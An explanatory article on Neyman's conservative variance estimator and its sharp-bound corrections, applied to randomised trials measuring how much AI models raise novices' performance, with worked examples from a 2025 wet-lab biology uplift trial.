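# Neyman's conservative variance estimator in randomised trials of AI assistance

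## What does an uplift trial estimate, and for whom?

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures how much people's performance on a task changes when they have access to an AI model. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of participants a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, leave the rest with everyday tools such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do. The result is an estimate with some error, because a different random split of the same people would have given a different number. In 1923 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to gauge that error from a single experiment. His formula tends to overstate the error, so statisticians call it conservative.

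Researchers have run such trials in biology, cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine, among other fields. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of them and discussed 16 studies. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven aimed, at least partly, to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

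An uplift trial can compare two AI models without including an arm that works without AI. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to achieve what those with the older one did in eight. This result measures the newer model's advantage over the older one. In the stricter sense, an uplift trial has an arm that works without any model, and uplift is the gain over that arm.

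### Why the error matters for release decisions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards to keep the model from helping with weapons. It described this as a precaution, taken because the model had improved so much on the company's evaluations that Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" meaningful help to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists those evaluations, which included uplift trials.

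A developer can rule out a large uplift only if the upper end of the estimated range falls below it. Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 2 percentage points. If the margin of error is about 2 points, an uplift of 15 points is hardly credible, but if the margin is 20 points, the developer has ruled out very little. A method that overstates the error will therefore fail to rule out large effects more often than it should. This favours caution when a company must rule out uplift before it relaxes its safeguards, but it delays safeguards when a company or regulator waits for proof of uplift before acting.

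The size of the effect matters too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in 2025. After learning that the trial had found no significant uplift, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without. These estimates are judgments, and the respondents disagreed widely at first, but they show that the size of the effect a trial finds can change how its readers judge the risk.

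Developers also have to make one trial serve for several models. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, wrote for METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a careful trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while his own trial was running. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model. The judgment remains uncertain even with more evidence of every kind. In September 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5.1 model below its threshold for replacing rare weapons expertise, but held this view "with some uncertainty".

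### Two outcomes for each participant

Maya, an invented participant, has eight weeks to complete a laboratory task. She would complete it with a model but not with the internet alone. If we code success as 1 and failure as 0, her two potential outcomes are Y(1) = 1 with the model and Y(0) = 0 without it, and the effect of the model on her is 1 − 0 = 1. No experiment can measure that effect, because Maya goes through the eight weeks once, in one arm of the trial (one of the groups that the researchers compare), and her outcome in the other arm remains unknown.

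Other participants have other pairs. Some would succeed either way and some would fail either way, so for them the effect is 0. A few might fail because of the model, say by following bad advice, and their effect is −1. The average uplift, usually written τ, is the mean of these individual effects over all N participants in the trial:

τ = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

On a pass/fail task, the average uplift equals the share of participants who would succeed only with the model minus the share who would succeed only without it. An average of zero may mean that the model changed nobody's result, or that it helped ten people and held back ten others. The average is the same in both cases, but someone worried about misuse would care a good deal about the ten it helped.

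Giving each person just two potential outcomes assumes that "with the model" means the same thing throughout the trial and that Maya's result doesn't depend on which arm her neighbours are in. Paskov and colleagues point out that language models make such assumptions harder to meet, because developers update the models during a study and people can pass on what they learn from them.

The researchers now use complete randomisation to decide who gets the model. They fix the number of places in the model arm beforehand and make every possible group of that size equally likely. With 77 places and 153 people, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible groups, and Maya belongs to slightly more than half of them. The researchers then subtract the mean outcome in the other arm from the mean outcome in the model arm. For a pass-or-fail task, this difference in means is the difference between two success rates.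 Every participant has the same chance of being in the model arm, so neither arm is systematically stronger, and the difference in means averages exactly τ over all possible assignments.

The estimate from a single assignment can still differ from the true average effect. Suppose Maya, who succeeds with the model and fails without it, is in the model arm. If chance had swapped her with a control participant who fails under either condition, the model arm would have one fewer success out of 77 and the control arm would have the same number as before. The estimate would be 1.3 percentage points lower, even though the 153 people and their abilities would be the same.

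The standard error is the standard deviation of the difference in means across every possible assignment, so it indicates how far from τ a single trial's estimate typically lies. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because it depends on outcomes that nobody saw. Researchers estimate it instead, and Neyman's variance formula is one way to do so.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. An estimated uplift of 10 points with a standard error of 4 gives an interval from 2.2 to 17.8 points. The 95% means that if we could rerun the random assignment many times with the same people, about 95% of the intervals would contain τ, provided that the standard error is right and the estimates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. If the standard error is too large, the share of intervals that contain τ tends to be higher.

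### Access and use

Suppose Maya is randomly assigned to the model arm but never opens the model. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts her in that arm, because it compares people by the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. It therefore estimates the effect of being given access to the model, which is different from the effect of using it. Comparing people who used the model with people who did not would lose the benefit of randomisation, because heavy users may be keener, or more stuck, than the rest.

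Estimating the effect of use from the effect of access takes extra assumptions. If access changes nothing for people who don't use the model, and nobody in the control arm obtains one, then the average effect among users is the effect of access divided by the share of the model arm who used it. For example, if the effect of access is 10 points and half of the model arm used the model, users gained 20 points on average.

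Which of the two effects is more relevant to a decision depends on the danger in question. A developer that releases a model gives people access but doesn't control how they use it, so the effect of access fits the release decision fairly well. It fits less well when the concern is a determined person who would certainly use the model heavily.

### Whose average?

τ is the average uplift for the recruited participants only. They make up the finite population, and their potential outcomes are fixed, so all the uncertainty about τ comes from random assignment.

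Readers of a trial usually want to know about a wider population than its participants, such as all novices with some scientific training. If we imagine that the participants are a random sample from this population, uncertainty about its average uplift comes from the sampling as well as from the random assignment.

Neyman's argument starts from the finite population. Whether a result is informative about a wider population depends on how the participants entered the trial, which is seldom by random draw.

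### The Active Site trial

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory illustrates these definitions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks formed a "core sequence" that stands in for a biological procedure with potential for misuse. The materials themselves were low-risk. Seventy-seven participants had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and on the network.

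The team recruited around Boston, advertising at universities and community events, and on social media and recruitment platforms. Applicants had to be adults, be free for the whole period, and have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. Four in five were undergraduates. They were not a random sample from a larger group, so the finite population is these 153 mostly young people from the Boston area who were available for the summer.

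Participants first stated whether they preferred the morning or the afternoon session. Within each of these two subgroups, or strata, an independent statistician assigned people to the arms with equal probability. Hong and colleagues call the method "stratified simple randomization". Simple randomisation is like tossing a coin for each person, so it leaves the sizes of the arms to chance, whereas complete randomisation fixes them. This difference matters little once people have been assigned. Given how many people ended up in each arm of each session, every split with those numbers was equally likely, so one can analyse each session as a small completely randomised trial. A calculation that uses only the arm totals of 77 and 76 ignores the sessions and is therefore an approximation.

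The organisers used strata because the two arms worked in separate spaces, each of which had to have enough benches. Separating the arms also made it harder for a model's advice to reach the internet arm, but it meant that everyone in an arm shared the same surroundings.

The assessors were blinded to whose work they were judging. Two coordinators, who knew the assignments but did not judge the results, collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before evaluation. But the participants knew which arm they were in, so the effect of access includes any boost from expecting help or discouragement from not having it.

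The researchers chose their primary estimand, the main quantity that the trial set out to estimate, before they saw who had been in which arm. It was the difference between the arms in the proportion of participants who completed all three core tasks. They analysed all 153 participants by intention to treat, including 25 who left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions. Use of the models in the model arm ranged from none, for two people who dropped out within 48 hours, to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Four people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools.

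Four of the 77 people in the model arm completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The estimated average uplift is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. One more success in the model arm would have almost closed the gap and two would have reversed it, so the minus sign means very little. The upper end of the interval is more informative. Before the result was out, the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected were 27% with models and 12% without. That 15-point gap is far outside the interval, but the interval does include a gain of 6 points, which would have nearly doubled the internet arm's success rate.

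Cell culture, one of the core tasks, was much easier, and the models seem to have helped with it. In the model arm 53 people (68.8%) succeeded, compared with 42 (55.3%) in the internet arm. The difference is 13.6 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 28.1 that just includes zero. Because 75 of the 77 people in the model arm used a model at least once, the division described above barely changes the estimate. It gives about 14 points for the effect of use, ignoring the four people in the internet arm. However, a single question can count as use, so this figure doesn't measure what a skilled user would have gained. The model arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the differences across all five ranged from −2.8 to 13.6 points.

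All of these numbers are for the models available that summer. Two new models arrived in August, well into the trial, so Y(1) is the outcome with access to a changing set of models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on a part of the work that needs no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The estimate depends at least as much on the choice of task. In a trial conducted entirely on computers, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

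Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned in advance. They fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a probability for every possible size of effect, to the results of all five tasks together. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated that the success rate with AI models was 1.42 times the rate without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the Bayesian model is right). The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. For the core sequence alone, the ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site gives this second range in its summary for general readers.

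Hong and colleagues read the pooled result as a modest benefit, and as evidence against an effect larger than about 2.6-fold. The evidence against a larger effect is firmer than the evidence for a benefit, because both intervals include ratios below 1, which would mean that the models did harm. It still assumes that the five tasks have enough in common for each to be informative about the others. The pooled ratio of 1.42 is also not what the trial set out to estimate. It is a prediction for people and tasks that the researchers never observed, and it requires a statistical model of how people and tasks vary. The estimate of −1.4 points relies only on the random assignment and describes the 153 people who took part.

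## What is Neyman's variance estimator, and why is it conservative?

In 1921 Neyman became a statistician at an agricultural research institute in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Agricultural researchers compared crop varieties by sowing them on different plots of one field. A plot carries only one variety at a time, so nobody learns what the others would have yielded there, just as nobody learns how Maya would have done in the other arm. Neyman published his answer in Polish in 1923, and part of it appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman's *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990).

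Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, with one ball per plot showing the yield that the variety would give there. When a plot's ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for that plot vanish from all the others. In an uplift trial the plots are participants and there are two urns, one for outcomes with the model and one for outcomes without it. Neyman worked out how much the difference between two averages varies from one set of draws to another. He also rejected the belief, then common among agricultural writers, that probability theory applies only if yields follow a bell curve. His variance formula holds for outcomes of any kind, including passes and failures.

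### A trial with four participants

Suppose that Maya takes part in a trial with three other people, Ben, Carla and David, and that two of the four get the model. Maya and David would succeed only with the model, Carla would succeed either way, and Ben would fail either way. The outcomes for Maya, Ben, Carla and David, in that order, are 1, 0, 1, 1 with the model and 0, 0, 1, 0 without it. The true average uplift is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

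There are six ways to choose the two people who get the model. The last column of the table gives Neyman's estimate of the variance, explained below.

| In the model arm | Outcomes with the model | Outcomes in the other arm | Estimated uplift | Neyman's variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, Ben | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Maya, Carla | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maya, David | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
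| Ben, Carla | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ben, David | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Carla, David | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The six estimates average 1/2, the true uplift. Four of them differ from it by 1/2 and two equal it, so the variance, the average squared difference, is (4 × 1/4) / 6 = 1/6. The true standard error is the square root of that, about 0.41.

### The variance formula

Listing every assignment is impossible for 153 people, but a short derivation gives the same answer. Call the number of people in the model arm N₁ and the number in the other arm N₀. Carla's success adds 1/N₁ to the estimate if she is in the model arm and subtracts 1/N₀ if she is in the other. Being in the model arm therefore makes her contribution higher by 1/N₁ + 1/N₀. For any participant, this "swing" is

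aᵢ = Yᵢ(1)/N₁ + Yᵢ(0)/N₀

The difference in means equals the sum of the swings of the people in the model arm, minus the total of all N participants' outcomes without the model divided by N₀. The amount subtracted is the same for every assignment, so the estimate varies only because chance decides whose swings go into the sum. The question is now about drawing N₁ numbers from N without replacement, and a standard result gives the variance of their sum as N₁N₀/N times the variance of all N numbers. (All the variances of fixed quantities here divide by N − 1.) Writing out the variance of the swings gives

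Variance = (N₁N₀/N) × [S₁²/N₁² + S₀²/N₀² + 2S₁₀/(N₁N₀)]

S₁² is the variance of everyone's outcomes with the model and S₀² the variance of everyone's outcomes without it. S₁₀ is the covariance of the two, which is positive when people who do well with the model also tend to do well without it. The effect variance, Sτ², is the variance of the individual effects, and because each effect is the difference between two outcomes, Sτ² = S₁² + S₀² − 2S₁₀. Using this to replace the covariance gives Neyman's formula:

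Variance = S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − Sτ²/N

For the four participants, S₁² and S₀² are both 1/4. The individual effects are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so Sτ² is 1/3. The formula gives 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/12 = 1/6, which matches the value from the list.

S₁²/N₁ reflects chance in who is assigned to the model arm. That arm's average is less reliable when people's outcomes with the model vary more and when the arm has fewer people. S₀²/N₀ does the same for the other arm. The minus sign before the effect variance is more surprising, since it means that the estimate varies less when the model's effect differs more from person to person.

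In the four-person trial, Carla's swing is 1 and Ben's is 0, so the estimated effect depends a good deal on which arm each of them lands in. Maya and David each have a swing of 1/2, which is the average. When the arms are equal in size, anyone whose result depends on the model has a swing of 1/2, whether the model helps or harms them. People who would succeed or fail regardless have swings of 1 or 0. If we hold the two overall success rates fixed, a population with more people whose result depends on the model has fewer people at these extremes, so the estimated effect varies less from one random assignment to another.

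### Why nobody can estimate the last term

The model arm is a random sample of the participants, so the variance of its outcomes, s₁², is an unbiased estimate of S₁². This means that its average over all possible assignments is S₁². The same holds for s₀² and S₀² in the other arm. Estimating Sτ² would require both outcomes for the same person, but we observe only one outcome per person.

Suppose that Ben, instead of Carla, is the one person who would succeed without the model. The success rates are still 3/4 with the model and 1/4 without it, and S₁² and S₀² are still 1/4. But the model now helps Maya, Carla and David (an effect of 1 each) and harms Ben (an effect of −1), so the effect variance is 1. The formula gives 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/4 = 0. All four people have the same swing, so every possible assignment produces an estimate of exactly 1/2.

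Researchers who see two successes in the model arm and one success and one failure in the other could be studying either group of four. Their estimate has a standard error of 0.41 in one group and zero in the other, and they can't tell from their results which group they have.

Neyman faced the same gap. He wrote his formula with r, the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot, and Splawa-Neyman concluded that "it is necessary to take r = 1" because researchers can't calculate r directly. If the two sets of outcomes also vary by the same amount, a correlation of 1 means that the effect is identical for everyone and Sτ² is zero. The estimator that now carries his name leaves the effect variance out:

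V̂ = s₁²/N₁ + s₀²/N₀

On average, V̂ exceeds the true variance by Sτ²/N. Sτ² is a variance and cannot be negative, so V̂ is never too small on average, which is why it is called conservative. In the table, its six values average 1/4, while the true variance is 1/6. The difference of 1/12 is the effect variance, 1/3, divided by the four participants.

A simulation in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows how overestimating the variance affects confidence intervals. It uses three populations of 100 participants, 60 of them treated. All three populations have the same set of outcomes with treatment and the same set without it, but the outcomes are paired differently. The true variance is 0.036 when the treatment has the same effect on everyone, 0.020 when the outcomes are paired at random, and 0.007 when people with high outcomes under one condition have low outcomes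 under the other. Neyman's estimator averages 0.036 in all three. The nominal 95% intervals contain the true average effect in 94.7% of assignments with a constant effect, 98.9% with random pairing and 100% with reversed pairing.

### When the excess is zero

The excess disappears only if the model has the same effect on every participant. This is conceivable for an outcome such as hours saved, although people rarely respond so uniformly. It is close to impossible on a pass-or-fail task. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, point out that a constant effect on such a task can take only three values. An effect of 1 means everyone succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means the model changes nobody's result.

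Any true average uplift strictly between 0 and 100 points therefore guarantees that the effects differ. For pass-or-fail outcomes the effect variance also has a simple form:

Sτ² = N/(N − 1) × (share of participants whose result the model changes − τ²)

In the four-person trial, the model changes the result of half the participants and τ² is 1/4, which gives 4/3 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/3, as before. Researchers can estimate τ, but they don't know the share of participants whose result the model changes. They can work out the smallest share that fits the success rates, and the improved bounds are based on that.

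Neyman's estimator therefore gives no extra protection against false alarms if the model does nothing for anyone. In that case the effect variance is zero and, in a large trial, the intervals wrongly exclude zero about 5% of the time, as intended. The excess width appears when the model does change results, and it lowers the chance of detecting real uplift. Neyman suspected that, for this reason, agricultural researchers using the standard formula had often dismissed real differences between crop varieties as chance.

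*A First Course in Causal Inference* uses drug trials to show when a conservative variance estimator can be harmful. Overstating the variance does little harm if it makes a trial miss a drug's benefit, but it can hurt patients if the trial misses a side effect. In trials of AI assistance, uplift on a task that stands in for a hazardous one is closer to a side effect than to a benefit.

### Conservative on average

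The estimator is conservative on average over all possible assignments, but its estimate from a single trial can be too low. In two of the six assignments in the table, everyone in the model arm succeeds and everyone in the other arm fails. Neither arm shows any variation, so V̂ is 0, although the true variance is 1/6. Researchers who drew one of those assignments would report an uplift of 100 percentage points with no margin of error, when the true uplift is 50.

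The guarantee is also limited to the variance, while readers usually see its square root, the standard error. The six variance estimates are 50% too high on average, but their square roots average 0.402, slightly less than the true standard error of 0.408. Square roots shrink large numbers proportionately more than small ones, so an estimator that varies widely can be conservative for the variance but slightly too small, on average, for the standard error.

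Both problems shrink as a trial grows, because the sample variances get closer to the values they estimate. With dozens of people in each arm and plenty of successes and failures, V̂ will usually be near its average, so if it overestimates the true variance by a sizeable amount on average, it will also overestimate it in most trials. Small trials and trials with rare successes need separate treatment.

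### The cell culture result

The cell culture task in the Active Site trial, where 53 of 77 people succeeded in the model arm and 42 of 76 in the internet arm, meets those conditions fairly well. For pass-or-fail outcomes, as Ding and Dasgupta show, Neyman's estimator needs nothing but the success rates, p̂₁ and p̂₀, and the sizes of the arms:

V̂ = p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/(N₁ − 1) + p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/(N₀ − 1)

With p̂₁ = 0.688 and p̂₀ = 0.553, the model arm contributes 0.2145/76 = 0.00282 and the internet arm 0.2472/75 = 0.00330. The estimated variance is their sum, 0.00612, so the standard error is 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points. The 95% interval around the estimate of 13.6 points runs from −1.8 to 28.9.

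Hong and colleagues published an interval from −1.8 to 28.1. They used Newcombe's method, which computes a separate interval for each arm's success rate and combines the two. The separate intervals are lopsided because a success rate can't go above 100% or below 0%. The one for the model arm reaches 11.0 points below the observed 68.8% but only 9.2 points above it, which lowers the upper end of the combined interval. Neyman's interval is symmetrical by construction. The two methods' intervals differ by 0.8 points at one end, which is too little to change how the result is read. Like Neyman's method, Newcombe's makes no allowance for the effect variance.

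The omitted term could determine whether the interval includes zero. Suppose that the models would have turned failure into success for 28 of the 153 participants and success into failure for 7, which fits an average uplift of about 13.7 points. The effect variance would then be about 0.21. Subtracting 0.21/153 from V̂ reduces the standard error from 7.8 points to 6.9, and the interval becomes 0.1 to 27.1, which just excludes zero. The trial cannot show how many participants the models harmed. An interval that narrowly includes zero is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, and weaker than it looks if the models may have helped some participants and harmed others.

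This calculation pools the morning and afternoon sessions, although the researchers randomised within each. To match the design, one would apply Neyman's estimator within each session, multiply each result by the square of that session's share of participants, and add the two products.

### The same number from a regression

Many researchers analyse trials with regression software and never compute V̂ directly. They fit a line that predicts each person's outcome from a variable equal to 1 in the model arm and 0 in the other. The slope is the difference in means. However, the usual standard error for the slope assumes that outcomes vary equally in both arms, which randomisation doesn't guarantee.

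"Robust" standard errors drop this assumption, and one version of them, known as HC2, reproduces Neyman's estimator exactly. *A First Course in Causal Inference* states the result and leaves the proof as an exercise, which takes four steps:

1. The regression predicts that each person will score their arm's average, so the residual eᵢ is the person's outcome minus that average. In the model arm the squared residuals add up to (N₁ − 1)s₁², by the definition of a sample variance.
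2. HC2 divides each squared residual by 1 minus the person's leverage, which measures how strongly their own outcome pulls the prediction for them. Each person in the model arm supplies 1/N₁ of the arm's average, so their leverage is 1/N₁ and the divisor is (N₁ − 1)/N₁. The sum becomes N₁s₁².
3. Each outcome in the model arm enters the slope with a weight of 1/N₁. Variances scale with the square of the weight, so the arm contributes N₁s₁²/N₁² = s₁²/N₁.
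4. The same steps for the other arm give s₀²/N₀, and the total is V̂.

*Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) does similar algebra for experiments that test several treatments at once. Each unit's leverage is again one divided by the size of its group.

The oldest robust formula, often named after Eicker, Huber and White, skips the division in the second step. This multiplies Neyman's variance term by (N₁ − 1)/N₁ for one arm and (N₀ − 1)/N₀ for the other. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) warns that the difference may matter when one arm is small. With ten people in an arm, that arm's term is 10% smaller than Neyman's.

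The usual, non-robust formula can be further off when the arms differ in size, because it roughly divides each arm's variance by the size of the other arm. In the textbook's example, a job training experiment with an estimated effect of $1,794 on yearly earnings, the usual standard error is $633, while Neyman's formula and HC2 both give $671. For the cell culture task, all of these methods give a standard error of 7.8 points, since the arms had 77 and 76 people and their outcomes varied by similar amounts. Researchers who give most participants the model, perhaps to collect more conversations, would have to choose the formula more carefully.

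### Two other derivations

Neyman's formula is for complete randomisation, but researchers often restrict the assignment further. They may pair people with similar experience and give the model to one person in each pair, or they may redraw the assignment until the arms look alike. Some participants can then never be in the same arm, and there is no single obvious way to extend the formula. In *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments*, Chattopadhyay and Imbens (2025) look for principles that extend to these designs by rederiving Neyman's estimator in two ways, which they call the contrast and imputation approaches.

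The contrast approach uses comparisons in which the model's effect cancels out. In one assignment, Maya and David have the model and both succeed, while Ben fails and Carla succeeds without it. The four can be regrouped in two ways into pairs with one person from each arm. Maya and Ben average 1/2 and David and Carla average 1, a difference of −1/2. Maya and Carla average 1 and David and Ben average 1/2, a difference of 1/2. Each pair includes one person with the model, so if the model had the same effect on everyone, these differences would reflect only how the people themselves differ. The average of their squares is 1/4, which equals Neyman's estimate for this assignment. Chattopadhyay and Imbens prove that the match is exact whenever the arms are equal in size and the number of participants is a multiple of four.

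The imputation approach instead fills in each participant's missing outcome by assuming an effect that is the same for everyone. A computer can then redraw the assignment thousands of times and measure how much the estimate varies. If each participant has an equal chance of either arm, the resulting variance is conservative on average for any assumed effect fixed in advance. A poor guess also adds little to the variance in a completely randomised trial with equal arms. When the true effect is constant, the guess adds its squared error divided by N − 1, so with 150 participants a guess that is wrong by 10 points would add about 1% to a variance like the one for cell culture.

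With complete randomisation and equal arms, using the estimated uplift as the guess gives Neyman's estimator multiplied by (N − 2)/(N − 1), which is too small when the effect is constant. This factor reduces the estimate from 1/4 to 1/6 for the assignment just described, but with 150 participants it lowers the standard error by only 0.3%. Chattopadhyay and Imbens correct this by leaving each person's own outcome out of the estimate used to fill in their missing outcome.

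With matched pairs, the contrast approach gives the variance estimator that statisticians already use for that design, again when the number of participants is a multiple of four. Imputation works for designs too complicated for a formula, because it only requires researchers to repeat the random assignment on a computer. In simulations with 12 and 50 participants, Chattopadhyay and Imbens redrew assignments until the arms were well balanced. The leave-one-out version remained conservative, but imputation with the plain estimated uplift did not always do so.

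## How much of the excess variance can be removed without covariates?

Neyman's estimator in effect sets the effect variance to zero, but the outcomes in the two arms often rule this out. If 75% of people succeed with the model and 25% succeed without it, the model must change the result for at least half the participants, and its effect can't be the same for everyone. Statisticians can calculate the smallest effect variance that fits the outcomes and subtract the corresponding amount from Neyman's estimate. This narrows the confidence interval without using covariates, which are facts recorded about participants before assignment, such as their experience.

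A limit of this kind is a sharp bound if nobody could tighten it using only the outcomes in each arm. In 1988, James Robins published a variance estimator based on this idea for pass-or-fail outcomes. Aronow, Green and Lee extended the idea to outcomes of any kind in *Sharp Bounds on the Variance in Randomized Experiments* (2014). Ding and Dasgupta improved on Robins's estimator for pass-or-fail tasks.

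### Pass-or-fail outcomes

On a pass-or-fail task, the average uplift τ is the share of participants the model helps minus the share it harms. The share whose result it changes is the sum of the two, so

share changed = τ + 2 × share harmed

The share harmed can't be negative, so if τ is positive, the share changed is at least τ, and it equals τ only when the model harms nobody. If τ is negative, the share changed is at least −τ, by the same argument with help and harm swapped. Either way, it is at least |τ|, the absolute size of the uplift.

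For pass-or-fail outcomes, the effect variance is N/(N − 1) times the share changed minus τ². Replacing the share changed by its minimum and dividing by N gives Ding and Dasgupta's theorem:

Sτ²/N ≥ |τ|(1 − |τ|)/(N − 1)

The two sides are equal when the model harms nobody or helps nobody. This case is compatible with any pair of success rates, so the bound is sharp. For example, if 75% succeed with the model and 25% without it, a quarter of the participants might succeed either way, half only with the model, and a quarter not at all.

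The corrected estimator subtracts the bound from Neyman's, using the estimated uplift τ̂ in place of the true one:

V̂ᶜ = V̂ − |τ̂|(1 − |τ̂|)/(N − 1)

In the trial with Maya, Ben, Carla and David, the true uplift is 1/2, so the bound is (1/2 × 1/2)/3 = 1/12. This equals the entire excess because the model harms none of them. In the other version of the group, where the model helps three people and harms Ben, the excess is 1/4 and the bound is still 1/12. The remaining 1/6 is 2 × (share harmed)/(N − 1), and the share harmed can't be determined from the success rates.

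The subtraction is valid only for the recruited participants and only if their potential outcomes are fixed. If success also depends on chance on the day of the trial, the subtraction can remove too much variance.

### Worked examples

Ding and Dasgupta give an example in which 15 of the 20 people in one arm succeed and 5 of the 20 in the other. Neyman's estimate of the variance is 2 × 0.1875/19 = 0.0197. Subtracting the correction, 0.25/39 = 0.0064, lowers the estimate by 32%, to 0.0133. The standard error falls from 14.0 to 11.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval around the estimated uplift of 50 points shrinks from 22–78 to 27–73. Researchers using Neyman's estimator would need about 29 people per arm to get an interval that narrow.

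The gain is smaller for the cell culture task in the Active Site trial. The estimated uplift from Hong and colleagues' counts is 0.136, so the correction is 0.136 × 0.864/152 = 0.00077. Neyman's estimate was 0.00612, so the correction lowers the variance by about 13% and the standard error from 7.8 to 7.3 points. The interval becomes −0.8 to 27.9 instead of −1.8 to 28.9 and still includes zero. This calculation again pools the two sessions.

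The corrected figure of 7.3 points corresponds to the least favourable case, in which the models helped about 21 of the 153 participants and harmed nobody. At the other extreme allowed by the success rates, the models would have helped about 68 people and harmed about 48, and the standard error would be 3.5 points. Harm on that scale is hard to believe, but the counts alone can't rule it out.

For the trial's primary outcome (4 successes among 77 people against 5 among 76), the correction removes about 6% of the variance. The standard error falls from 3.8 to 3.7 percentage points, and the upper end of Neyman's interval falls from 6.1 to 5.9. With only nine successes in total, that interval is at best approximate. Even this small reduction depends heavily on chance, since with one more success in the model arm the correction would have removed only 0.3%.

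### Tasks that nobody completes without the model

Some tasks may be so hard that no participant would complete them unaided. The missing outcome of everyone in the model arm is then known, because it must be 0. Each person's individual effect is simply their outcome with the model, so the effect variance Sτ² equals S₁². The variance of outcomes without the model, S₀², is zero. Neyman's formula becomes

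Variance = S₁²/N₁ − S₁²/N = (1 − N₁/N) × S₁²/N₁

Neyman's estimator has expected value S₁²/N₁. With equal arms, N₁/N is 1/2, so the true variance is half this value, and the true standard error is 29% smaller than its square root.

This is because the other arm has a success rate of 0 whoever is in it, so it adds no error. The estimate is the success rate in the model arm, which estimates the success rate all N participants would have with the model. The trial is in effect a survey of half the participants' outcomes with the model. As in a poll of half the residents of a village, the only uncertainty about the average comes from the half not surveyed, and surveying everyone would remove it. Neyman's estimator doesn't account for this, and gives the same variance estimate as if the model arm came from an unlimited population.

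Suppose that 10 of 50 people succeed in the model arm and none of 50 in the other arm. Neyman's standard error is 5.7 percentage points and the corrected one is 4.1, so the interval around the 20-point uplift narrows from 9–31 to 12–28.

However, seeing no successes in the unaided arm doesn't prove that nobody could have succeeded there. If two of the 100 participants would succeed without the model, both land in the model arm in about a quarter of all assignments, and the researchers see no successes in the unaided arm. With a true uplift of 20 points, they could then safely remove 42% of the variance on average, but the formula would remove about half. The full reduction is safe only when there is good reason to think that no participant could do the task without a model.

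### When the correction is worth making

With N/2 people in each arm, Neyman's estimator is roughly 2[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/N, where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model. The correction is roughly |τ|(1 − |τ|)/N. Dividing one by the other gives a rule for equal arms:

share of the variance removed ≈ |τ|(1 − |τ|) / (2[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)])

The table applies the rule to several pairs of success rates. Hong and colleagues assumed one of these pairs, 18.8% and 40.4%, for the core tasks when they chose the size of their trial.

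| Success without the model | Success with the model | Variance removed | Fall in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 60% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 22% | 11% |
| 25% | 75% | 33% | 18% |
| 5% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| 0% | any rate above 0% and below 100% | 50% | 29% |

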